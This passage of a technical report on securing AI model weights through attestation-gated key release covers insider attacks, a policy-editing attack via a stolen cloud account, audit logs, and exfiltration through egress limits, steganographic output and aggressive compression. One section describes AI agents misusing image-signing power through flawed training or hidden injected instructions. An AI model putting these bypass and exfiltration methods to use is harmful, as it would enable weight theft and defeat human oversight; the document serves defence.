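| Insider | Power | Effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Host operator | Starts the guest and relays its messages | Stops them, as long as they use ordinary administrator tools |
| Image signer | Approves new guest images | Slows them if the policy lists individual measurements, but not if it accepts any signed image |
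| Policy editor | Decides which measurements or accounts can get the key | None, since the editor can change the conditions |
| Key-store administrator | Manages the key encryption key | None if they can export the key or grant access to it |
| Holder of emergency access | Can log in to a running guest, or has a recovery copy of the key | None |
| Staff who handle plaintext weights | Can read the weights during training, evaluation or research | None, since they don't need the key |

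Key gating exists to exclude one kind of insider, the host operator. Cloud providers can also restrict their operators in other ways. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to give its own operators no access to customers' data and which an outside firm has reviewed. They caution that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify. Operators who can't log in to a customer's machines may still be able to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services through the provider's administration interfaces.

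An image signer's power depends on the developer's key-release policy. If the policy lists approved measurements, a signer who approves an image that saves the decrypted weights to disk still needs someone to add that image's measurement to the list. If the policy instead accepts any image signed with the developer's release key, which saves work at every update, the signer can get the malicious image past the broker without anyone else's help.

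If the developer loses the key encryption key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable, so someone may keep a recovery copy of the key in a safe for emergencies. Whoever opens the safe can unwrap the data key without attestation.

The developer's insiders also need the encrypted weights, but these may be easy to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a developer can store them with less protection than the attested environment, for example in cloud storage, because nobody can decrypt them without the key. That reasoning doesn't hold for an insider who can get the key.

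### A stolen cloud administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on a developer that keeps its key in AWS's key management service. The attack doesn't require breaking any encryption or running a guest.

1. An attacker takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, for example through social engineering, an infected workstation, a leaked access token or a recruited employee.
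2. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them.
3. The attacker edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.
4. The service unwraps the data key at the attacker's request, and the attacker decrypts the weights on any computer.

The edit changes the release condition. If r is a request for the key, E the evidence sent with it and a the attacker's account, the new condition is:

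release(r) ⇔ pass(E) ∨ caller(r) = a

Here pass(E) stands for the broker's usual checks, and ∨ means "or". The attacker satisfies the right-hand side without presenting any evidence. The original checks stay in place, so the customer's guest still gets the key.

A more careful attacker could keep the attestation requirement and add their own image's measurement to the accepted list. The image would have to run on genuine hardware, but the release would look like any other attested release. A log would record the request in both cases, but the attacker could have the weights before anyone reads the log.

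Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights. By the same reasoning, so can anyone who can give themselves permission to edit it, or who can reset the password of someone with that permission. As a hypothetical example, a developer might list three people as users of the key while 30 others could add themselves. The developer needs to work out how many people could gain access in these ways.

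### What "no operator override" covers

Vendors of key-release systems sometimes make claims that appear to rule out this attack. *The On-Premises AI Dilemma* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a product from the security company Fortanix for deployments much like the 1 TB example. Its key manager releases the keys automatically after attestation, with "no operator override possible". If attestation fails, there is "no fallback, no manual override, no exception process".

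The operator Jaiswal describes is the customer's. He argues that the customer can't reach or influence the key manager, which the model provider controls. He doesn't discuss the model provider's administrators.

Insiders can bypass the protection in any product, because the software must match what the provider has authorized in advance, and someone at the provider does the authorizing. The provider also needs a routine way to add new measurements after security updates. An insider who can use that process can authorize a malicious image, and the key manager will release the key to it automatically, as designed.

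### Where the broker runs

Moving the broker changes who has this power.

| Location of the broker | Who gains power over the key | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | The developer's cloud administrators and the provider | One stolen account can be enough |
| Developer's own machine | The administrators of that machine | The developer has to build and protect the broker itself |
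| Inside an attested environment | Whoever approves the broker's image | The key is hard to store and the broker is hard to update |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider of a cloud key service has physical and network access to the broker and could bypass the policy. The 1 TB example otherwise involves no cloud provider, so using a cloud key service would add another company that the developer has to trust.

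The example's broker runs on the developer's own machine, so neither a cloud account nor a cloud provider controls it. But the machine still has an administrator who can edit the list of measurements or replace the broker program. An attacker who takes over that administrator's account could do much the same as the attacker in the AWS case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this setup "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor" is therefore too strong.

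A broker inside an attested environment gives administrators the least power, because nobody can log in and copy a key that never leaves the environment. If the release policy is part of the measured image, nobody can edit it in place either.

The same properties also have drawbacks. Where an environment has no persistent storage, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key. If the hardware is on the customer's premises, the customer could cut the power at any time, and the developer would have to encrypt and ship the terabyte of weights again.

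Updates are harder still, because a new version of the broker has a new measurement and the old version needs a rule for deciding whether to hand over the key. If one employee's signature is enough, that employee can write a version that publishes the key. If the old version never hands over the key, the key is lost at the first update. The developer therefore still has to trust someone, but it can require several signatures and build that rule into the measured code.

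### Approval by two or more people

At the security level designed to stop insiders, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each time someone copies the full weights, for instance to set up a new data center. RAND also wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes long delays. The developer could apply the same rules to the release policy.

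Suppose ten administrators can each change the policy, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of compromising any one of them. If n is the number of administrators and p is that chance, the probability that the attacker can change the policy is:

- with one approval: 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 9.6 percent
- with two approvals: 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1), or about 0.4 percent

The 1 percent figure is illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic. If all ten administrators log in through the same identity service, an attacker who controls that service can act as any two of them. The second approver may also have little basis for judging the image, since a malicious image's measurement looks no different from a legitimate one's. The second approver adds protection only by rebuilding the image or checking that someone independent has done so.

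RAND warns that two-person approval fails if anyone can bypass it, for example by running a command that forces a change through or by editing the files directly. In the AWS case, requiring two people to review policy changes in the developer's code repository would not have stopped the attacker, who edited the policy in AWS itself. The broker has to enforce this requirement, for instance by rejecting any policy without two valid signatures.

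### Separating image, policy and key duties

The developer can also divide the work so that nobody controls the whole chain. One group builds and signs images, another edits the policy, and another runs the key store. Getting a malicious image accepted then requires both someone to build it and a policy editor to accept it.

This works only if the key store limits what its own administrator can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a good key management service never reveals its keys and allows only a few operations with them, such as decryption. But an administrator who can grant permission to decrypt can get the weights decrypted without seeing the key. In a cloud account, one top-level administrator may be able to do all three jobs, even if the organization assigns them to different people. Policy editors must also be unable to add rules that skip attestation, or they could give themselves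 access without running any image.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. If each customer's copy has its own key, someone who steals a key still needs the copy it decrypts. This helps less with weights than with most data, because every copy contains the same model and a thief needs to decrypt only one.

Separating duties also requires more people, while RAND wants as few as possible to have access. For its third security level, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network. It also suggests that permissions expire unless renewed. Some experts RAND interviewed said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Duties can be separated under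 a low limit if each added person can do only one step and none can read the weights.

### Plaintext copies outside the gate

These controls do not affect people who use the weights before encryption. RAND lists five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and deployment on another organization's premises. The gate in the 1 TB example covers only the last.

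A training run usually saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. A developer that keeps 20 checkpoints of 1 TB each in plaintext has 20 TB of weights on its storage servers, and the last few checkpoints may be almost as good as the finished model. Evaluation teams and researchers may have their own copies. At RAND's second security level, researchers can copy weights to other servers as long as the copies meet the same security requirements. From the third level on, they can't make extra copies themselves.

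RAND also recommends that even authorized users have no direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They would instead use software that runs the model for them. To let researchers fine-tune the model without receiving the weights, RAND proposes one function that runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another that sends the training signal back through the model.

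Such functions need careful design. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight, which a user could call repeatedly until they have them all. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows would break its rule, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. A developer that adopted the rule would have to rebuild some of its researchers' tools.

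Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with the plaintext that training leaves behind:

- **Destroy it.** The developer secures the training servers as well as it can, encrypts the finished weights and then deletes every plaintext copy.
- **Never create it outside.** The developer trains the model inside an attested environment and encrypts the weights there, so that even its own staff never have them in plaintext.

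A developer can delete its plaintext copies of the weights, but nobody can prove that an employee didn't copy them earlier. Deletion also makes the key more valuable, because a developer that loses it has to pay to train the model again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A recovery key would prevent this loss, but whoever holds it becomes another insider who can bypass the gate. RAND recommends having no recovery route at its highest security level.

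Training inside attested environments would close the gap more completely, but it's harder. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, while NVIDIA limits Blackwell to eight GPUs per guest. The developer would have to spread a run across many guests and protect every connection between them. Researchers also change training code often, so the developer would need a policy that accepts new images quickly, which would give more power to whoever approves them.

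Generating and keeping the key inside an attested environment does little on its own to stop insiders. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, an employee can copy the plaintext weights from there without the key.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's case shows how an employee of an AI company can use valid access to copy secrets. Ding became a software engineer at Google in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a startup in China and began founding his own company there. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

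A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because the evidence didn't show that Ding "knew or intended" at the time to benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

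The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, not model weights. Such knowledge is harder to secure than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while technical know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Copying a terabyte of weights is also more likely to attract attention than copying 2,000 pages of documents, because the weights are a much larger amount of data.

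Still, Ding's method would work on plaintext weights wherever staff can read and upload files. He used his own account, and a key broker would have had no request to refuse. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued many Google employees and contractors had access to much of the material. The jury rejected the defense, but such broad access would make theft easier at any company.

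The sentence is also a weak deterrent for someone who could sell a model worth tens of millions of dollars. RAND's other measures against insiders are meant to detect them earlier, through background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights, and training in how to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. In most cases, then, colleagues had no such warning to report.

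### AI agents that change the image

The people who can change an approved image increasingly work with AI agents. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. If agents also write the serving software, an agent that can change the guest image has part of an image signer's power. It may misuse that power because of a mistake, a flaw in its training, or instructions an attacker hid in a file it reads.

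RAND's rule calls for approval by two people, and a developer shouldn't count an agent as one of them. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, the same hidden instruction may mislead both, so the two approvals aren't independent. The developer should also keep agents from obtaining signing keys, emergency credentials or permission to edit the policy, since an agent with a cloud administrator's account could make the same policy edit as the attacker in the AWS case.

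Human reviewers may not keep up with the code that agents produce, and a tired reviewer will approve changes without reading them closely. This is another reason why the program that handles the weights should be small and rarely changed, so that two people can read each change in full.

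## What key gating does add

A developer that doesn't gate its key would still encrypt the weights. It would store the key in a service that releases the key to any caller with the right credential, such as a password or an access token, and its servers would decrypt the weights into ordinary memory. The value of gating is what it adds to that arrangement.

Suppose the developer runs the 1 TB model on 100 servers rented from a cloud provider and keeps the key service on its own machine. If A is the set of accounts that may decrypt, an ordinary key service applies this rule to a request r:

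release(r) ⇔ caller(r) ∈ A

A gated service can keep that rule and add the checks on the evidence E:

release(r) ⇔ caller(r) ∈ A ∧ pass(E)

The gated rule accepts only requests that the ordinary rule would also accept, so gating can't make it easier to get the key released. That is no longer true if the developer drops the account check because the attestation evidence seems to make it redundant.

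### The same weights under two kinds of key

| Attacker | Ordinary access-controlled key | Gated key | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a storage bucket | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext | None |
| Host administrator | Reads the plaintext weights with standard tools | Gets only ciphertext from the guest's memory | Large |
| Cloud employee with control of the host | Reads the plaintext weights with standard tools | Gets only ciphertext from the guest's memory | Large |
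| Holder of a leaked credential | Gets the data key from any computer | Gets nothing without valid evidence | Large, unless the credential allows policy edits |
| Unapproved machine | Gets the data key if it has a credential | Gets nothing unless someone forges evidence | Large, until a forgery |
| Attacker inside the guest | Copies the weights | Copies the weights | None |
| Image signer | Can approve an image that leaks | Can do the same, but may need a policy editor to accept the measurement | Small |
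| Person with physical access | Can copy the server's credential from its disk or read its memory | Has to attack the processor, the GPU or the memory bus | Moderate |

The bucket thief fails in both cases because of the encryption, which doesn't need a gate.

Hardware isolation keeps host administrators from reading the guest's memory, but without key gating they could easily get around it. A new guest starts from an image that isn't secret, so the credential it uses to request the key has to come from somewhere else, usually through the host. An administrator could copy that credential in transit, start an unprotected machine and request the key from there. With gating, the guest doesn't need a starting secret because it creates its own key pair, which the hardware attests to.

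The cloud employee's row assumes that the broker stays on the developer's own machine and not in the provider's key service.

In its *Security Model*, Cohere says that its own operators and support staff, the cloud provider, the software that schedules the servers, and other tenants can't read customers' prompts. The remaining risks it lists are side channels, deep physical access, traffic patterns and an operator who stops the service. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it agrees with the table on which attackers the hardware stops.

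The benefit of key gating against physical access is the hardest to grade. Someone with access to an ordinary server may need only a screwdriver to take the disk. To attack a gated guest, they need something like the interposer from TEE.fail, which is cheap but takes skill and planning. Key gating therefore helps against a curious technician but adds little protection against a determined attacker.

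### Fewer places to defend

With the ordinary key, the developer has to defend every place that holds a credential, since an attacker needs only one. In the example, these might be the 100 servers, 40 staff laptops and 10 services that deploy or monitor the model, 150 in total. The list also grows by accident, because an engineer who pastes a token into a script also puts it into the script's backups.

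With key gating, the 40 laptops and 10 services drop off the list, except for any that can change the policy. The 100 servers stay, but the developer only has to defend the guest software and the physical machine on each, because the host's operating system, monitoring tools and administrators can no longer access the weights through normal means. The build system, the key service and the people who run them also stay on the list.

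Gating also requires the developer to trust the chip makers' attestation keys and whoever verifies the evidence, which an ordinary key doesn't. Cohere, for example, trusts Intel's verification service and says that some low-level platform firmware is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect it. For most developers this is a good trade, because a few chip makers are harder to compromise than 50 assorted laptops and services. But a failure at a chip maker affects every developer that relies on its chips.

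One forged attestation undoes much of this reduction. An attacker with a signing key from a chip that the policy accepts can satisfy pass(E) from any computer that can reach the broker. The gated rule then becomes the ordinary rule, caller(r) ∈ A. The credentials on all 150 machines matter again, and so does access to the storage bucket, because the attacker also needs the encrypted files.

For that reason, the developer shouldn't relax its older controls when it adopts gating. If it keeps its account checks, accepts requests only from the data center's network and restricts the bucket, someone with a forged report still needs a valid account, access to that network and a copy of the encrypted weights. If it puts the encrypted weights on a public download server because they can't be used without the key, one forged report could be enough to obtain the decrypted weights.

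If the evidence identifies the chip, limiting the policy to the developer's own 100 chips also helps in a cloud data center. Otherwise, an attacker could buy the same model of server and extract its signing key at home, without going near the provider's building. The limit means the attacker has to extract a key from one of those 100 chips.

### What a release record holds

Ordinary key services can also keep logs, which typically show which account used which key and when. If the account belongs to a server, the developer still doesn't know whether that server made the request or what software it was running. A gated service receives evidence of both and can save it.

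| Field | Illustrative value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 02:14:07 | Matching the release to a restart |
| Evidence | The signed processor and GPU reports, with the nonce | Repeating the checks later |
| Measurement | The hash of image 41 | Finding every release to a flawed image |
| Key | The data key for this model's third encrypted copy | Knowing which files are at risk |
| Verdict | Released, or refused with a reason | Separating failed attempts from successful ones |

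The attestation evidence is the most useful field in the log after someone discovers a new flaw. When Shen and Qin published BadFuse, for instance, a developer who had logged the evidence could have searched for every key release to a Milan processor. With an ordinary log, the developer would have had to ask the cloud provider which processors each account had been running on, possibly months earlier.

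Records of refused key requests are also worth keeping, because different reasons for refusal call for different follow-ups. In NVIDIA's flow, the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or guest measurements, an unexpected runtime policy, disabled security features, revoked certificates and an unapproved GPU state. Unexpected firmware on all 100 servers probably means the provider installed an update. A single request at 3 a.m. with an unknown measurement may mean someone is testing a modified image.

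A forged entry looks just like a genuine one, so the developer can find it only by noticing that the release shouldn't have happened.

### One hundred restarts a week

Suppose the developer restarts each of its 100 servers once a week, and each guest requests the data key when it starts. The log should then show 100 releases a week, and any additional release would need an explanation.

Real servers also crash. If each has a 2 percent chance of an unplanned restart in a given week, the developer should expect about two extra releases. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, so an alarm that goes off at 101 would go off almost every week and people would soon ignore it. The developer should instead match each release to a recorded restart of a particular server. Here is a bad week:

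| Event | New log entries | What the developer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scheduled restarts | 100 releases | Every release matches a restart |
| Server 12 crashes and starts again | 1 release | The release matches the crash |
| Someone tries a leaked credential from a laptop | 1 refusal | The request came without evidence |
| A forger obtains the key with false evidence | 1 release | No server restarted at that time |
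| An administrator accepts a malicious image and runs it | 1 release | The measurement is new, and no planned update explains it |
| An attacker copies the weights from server 40's memory | None | Nothing |
| Someone uses the recovery copy of the key | None | Nothing |

Two of the 103 releases in the log are thefts, and the matching finds both. It can't find the copy taken from server 40, because that server got its key in a normal release on Monday and the attacker had no reason to request another. The recovery key bypasses the broker, so the safe that holds it needs its own log.

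The count is accurate only if every start produces a key request. If the image saves the data key on the guest's encrypted disk to make restarts faster, the weekly total falls well below 100 and no longer reflects the number of starts. The developer would have to forbid this in the image and check for it in the audit.

An attacker can also replace an expected key release instead of adding one. Someone who controls server 37's host could restart the server, block the real guest's request and send a forged one. The log would then show one restart and one release, as expected. But the real guest would have no key and couldn't load the model, so server 37 would stay idle. The developer would notice this only if it also compared the releases with the list of servers that resumed service.

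### Making the record worth something

The log of key releases has to be stored where the people it might incriminate can't edit it. NVIDIA's design assigns "release audits" to the key-release authority, which also owns the reference values and the release policy. An administrator there who can change both the policy and the log can accept a malicious image, use it, and erase the evidence from both.

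A better arrangement sends each entry to a system that other people run, and the broker releases the key only after that system confirms the entry. The broker can also chain the entries:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

H is a hash function and h_i is the running value after entry i. Removing or changing an entry changes every later value. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate those values, so someone outside the administrator's team, such as the security department or an auditor, has to keep a recent h_i to compare with the log.

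None of this detects an administrator who replaces the broker program with one that releases keys and logs nothing. Running the broker in an attested environment would help, since the measured code could require the broker to log each release before sending the key.

To know what to expect, the developer also needs a schedule of restarts, a list of servers and a record of planned image updates. Most large operators already have this information, but often in a different department from the one that reads security logs.

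Finally, someone has to act on the log entries in time. Nobody can take back a released key, so a reviewer who reads the log every Friday may learn of a forged release four days after the thief finished decrypting. Learning of it then is too late to protect the weights, but it lets the developer find out how the forger got in, stop further releases, warn its partners and call the police.

To protect the weights, the developer has to turn the expected schedule into a rule. The broker could release keys automatically during planned restarts and hold every other request until a person on duty approves it. With two crashes a week and a 15-minute wait for each, the developer would lose half a server-hour a week out of 16,800, or about 0.003 percent of capacity. The person on duty needs to check that the server named in the request actually crashed, because otherwise approval only delays the key's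 release.

### Keeping the broker offline between loads

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an offline key service for especially risky models, which goes further than holding requests for approval. It doesn't affect a running guest, which already has the weights in memory.

In the example, the developer could connect the broker for two hours every Monday night and restart the 100 servers in four groups of 25, so that 75 keep working. The broker would be reachable for 2 of the week's 168 hours, or 1.2 percent. Outside those hours, someone with a leaked credential or a forged report couldn't use it to request a key, and an attacker on the internet couldn't try to break into the broker.

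Connecting the broker only during set windows slows recovery. A server that crashes between windows waits about 83 hours on average for the next one. With two crashes a week, the developer loses about 166 server-hours, or 1 percent of its capacity, which one spare server would cover. If a power failure stopped all 100 servers between windows, the developer would need an emergency procedure to connect the broker early. An attacker could try to trigger or imitate that emergency, so the procedure should require at least two people.

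An offline broker forces a forger to send the request during a two-hour period on Monday night, when staff are on hand and know how many requests to expect. It doesn't stop a forger who is willing to wait and send it with everyone else's.

The method also works poorly when the broker runs in the most protective place, an attested environment that holds the key only in memory. The developer would then have to leave the broker running and disconnect the network instead.

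### Closed weights on customers' hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three settings where an owner may want to hide model weights from whoever runs the servers: cloud providers, edge providers with servers close to users, and customers who run the model themselves. On a customer's premises, the developer has only a contract and the key gate to protect the weights. Without the gate, the developer would have to trust the customer with plaintext weights or not ship them.

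Customers are increasingly asking AI labs to supply valuable frontier models for infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's legal borders, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

NVIDIA's 2026 reference design for this case divides the work among several parties and lists what each of them should not have.

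| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving code, workload image, approved measurements | Control of the customer's infrastructure, its data stores or its platform logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, which data enters the service, how long to keep it | Plaintext weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | The servers, firmware, network, storage and monitoring | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
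| Key-release authority | Reference values, release policy, key service | Administration of the servers, by default |

In the 1 TB example, the customer is both the data owner and the platform operator, and the developer is both the model provider and the key-release authority. NVIDIA trusts the platform operator to keep the service available. The operator can delete the workload, block its network or refuse to start it, so the customer can always switch the model off but shouldn't be able to read its weights.

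Attestation lets the broker enforce clauses restricting which software may load the weights and on which kind of hardware. For those clauses, it is what NVIDIA calls "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". The broker can't enforce a clause against copying the weights from a running guest, so the developer must still go to court to enforce it.

The release log is also weaker here than in the cloud. The customer decides when to restart its servers and can report as many crashes as it likes. The model provider can't check those reports against the platform logs unless the contract gives it access. A customer that wants to steal the weights doesn't need an extra key release, because it can attack one of its 100 expected guests with physical tools. The log still helps against other thieves, such as an employee of the customer who requests the key for a machine the customer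 never registered. It also gives both companies a shared record in a dispute.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open format for these deployments, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says that confidential AI today protects the customer from the model, while the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

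Siddique explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets out the release policy, including the accepted measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which operates the key broker, both sign it. The key release works much like the one in the 1 TB example, with a fresh challenge and a key sealed to the guest that supplied the evidence.

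A manifest signed by both parties improves on a plain list of measurements because neither party can change its terms alone without the change showing up in the signatures. This resembles two-person approval, except that the two people work for different organizations. A custodian that holds the key could still release it without following any manifest, so the builder has to trust the custodian or act as its own custodian.

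The broker also stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise, a customer could write a manifest that accepts its own image, sign it with its own keys and present it with the request, and all the signatures would be valid. As Siddique points out, valid signatures alone don't give authority to a policy supplied by the caller.

The manifest also requires a guest to renew its authorization at set intervals after the key is released. If the guest fails to renew, it must stop serving and erase its key. A developer that wants to withdraw the model can refuse the next renewal. With hourly renewals, 100 servers would add 16,800 log entries each week, and a server that stopped renewing would be noticeable within about an hour.

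Like the hourly check on servers A and B, this works only if the guest behaves as intended. Even then, the guest needs a reliable clock, because a customer that could slow it could postpone the deadline. Erasing the key is also not enough if the plaintext weights stay in GPU memory. Siddique says developers have to connect the renewal to the serving software themselves, and that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is empty.

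Renewal also conflicts with keeping the broker offline, because guests can't renew every hour if the broker is reachable for only two hours a week. The developer has to choose between quick withdrawal and a broker that is hard to reach, or run a separate renewal service that has no access to the key.

### What OPAQUE has tested

There is still little evidence that the manifest works. OPAQUE describes it as a developer preview, and the specification hasn't reached version 1.0. Siddique's example creates a manifest and sends the broker two requests. The broker releases a placeholder key for the request with the approved measurement and refuses the other with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Both requests contain made-up attestation evidence, and the example uses no model or protected hardware.

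The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, covering the signatures on the manifest, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the history of models derived from other models. The reference software passes all of them, but OPAQUE wrote both the software and the tests. The tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification.

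Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of the software gave identical output for 5,948 files. These are the company's own claims. They show the protocol can run on such machines, but a terabyte of weights needs several GPUs, and a customer's own server room is harder to defend than Azure.

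OPAQUE acknowledges the main limits, which apply to any gated key. Siddique notes that an application with an approved export function "still has that function" after attestation. The company also refers readers to research on physical attacks that can extract a chip's signing key, and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Siddique's slogan therefore holds only if the customer doesn't physically attack the hardware.

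### How experts rank confidential computing

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society where progress would most improve AI security. "Implement confidential computing to protect key AI system components" ranked fourth in importance. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first, sharing information about incidents second, and permission systems for AI agents third. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, of the kind RAND has proposed, ranked eighth.

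The researchers first interviewed senior experts to collect candidate priorities. They then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the most promising ones. The importance score is the average of the experts' ratings. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out, and the researchers combined the results into a second ranking for cost-effectiveness. Cost here includes effort and coordination as well as money, and a priority scores lower if others are already working on it.

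Neither confidential computing nor the hardware module is among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Most of the ten are things people can write or organize, such as a library of security resources, standards, a common vocabulary and plans for responding to incidents. Confidential computing may have missed the list because it is hard to build or because chip makers are already investing in it, and the two lists don't distinguish between these reasons. If existing investment explains the low score, that would be good news for a developer, who could buy much of the work instead of doing it.

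The ranking reflects the judgment of a small group of experts, so the gap between fourth and fifth place may mean little. They also rated confidential computing as a whole, which covers code and data as well as weights. Their rating doesn't separate the value of gating a key from the value of isolating memory.

The paper isn't independent of the other sources on this subject either. Several of its authors work for RAND, and three work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this and says that independent reviewers received the disclosure before they read the paper. It also names the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, and confidential computing isn't among them.

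## Limits on moving the weights out

An attacker who can read the plaintext weights on a server still has to get them to another computer, usually over a network. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a machine or network in a given time. If the weights take up S bytes and the cap is R bits per second, sending them takes at least:

T = 8S / R

Copying the 1 TB model out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s, 9 days at 10 Mbit/s and 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. If the developer needs two days to notice the attacker and cut the connection, an attacker limited to 1 Gbit/s will already have all the weights, while one limited to 1 Mbit/s will have about 2 percent of them. An incomplete copy is much less useful than a complete one.

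The cap on outbound traffic can be low if the model only writes text. If 100 cloud servers together produce 10,000 tokens a second, and each token takes two bytes (enough for a vocabulary of 65,536), the output needs about 20 kilobytes a second, or 0.16 Mbit/s. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would allow about six times that. Images, audio and video need far more bandwidth.

The cap also has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic of all the servers. If each of the 100 servers may send 10 Mbit/s, an attacker who controls them all can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 2.2 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case with 10,000 servers, in which the attacker could finish before anyone has time to react.

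No developer can set the cap to zero, because the model has to answer its users. If the attacker replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, at 2 bytes per token, sending 1 TB would take about 1.6 years. Users would receive gibberish the whole time, so an attacker has to hide the data in text that looks normal (steganography), which carries much less data per token.

### Compressing the weights before theft

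The attacker can shorten all these times by compressing the weights. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and run fast. The attacker can compress the weights further because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further this lets compression go. They split each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared table, and repeated the step on the remaining error. After decompressing the model, they trained it further on public text. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

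| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Compressed and repaired | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 |
| Compressed and repaired | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.5 | 48.5 |

Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6 percent on the smaller model, so the recovered ability came from the compressed weights, not the extra training.

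Brown and colleagues compressed a model about 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per weight, but its score dropped by 1.6 points and it predicted ordinary text noticeably worse than the original. These results are a little weaker than their conclusion that 16-fold compression is possible without reducing performance. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two models aren't directly comparable.

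The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might survive 160-fold compression, but the researchers didn't run full evaluations of that model. They based the figure only on how close the compressed weights are to the originals. They also didn't test any model near the size of the 1 TB example.

A developer should still plan for a 16-fold reduction from 16-bit weights, which leaves one bit per weight. The example's weights are already down to 8 bits each, so the reduction is 8-fold, from 1 TB to 125 GB. In their estimate of theft times, Brown and colleagues assume 32-fold compression, which would leave 62.5 GB but reduce quality more.

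| Route | 1 TB | 125 GB | 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| Every answer replaced, 10,000 tokens a second | 1.6 years | 72 days | 36 days |

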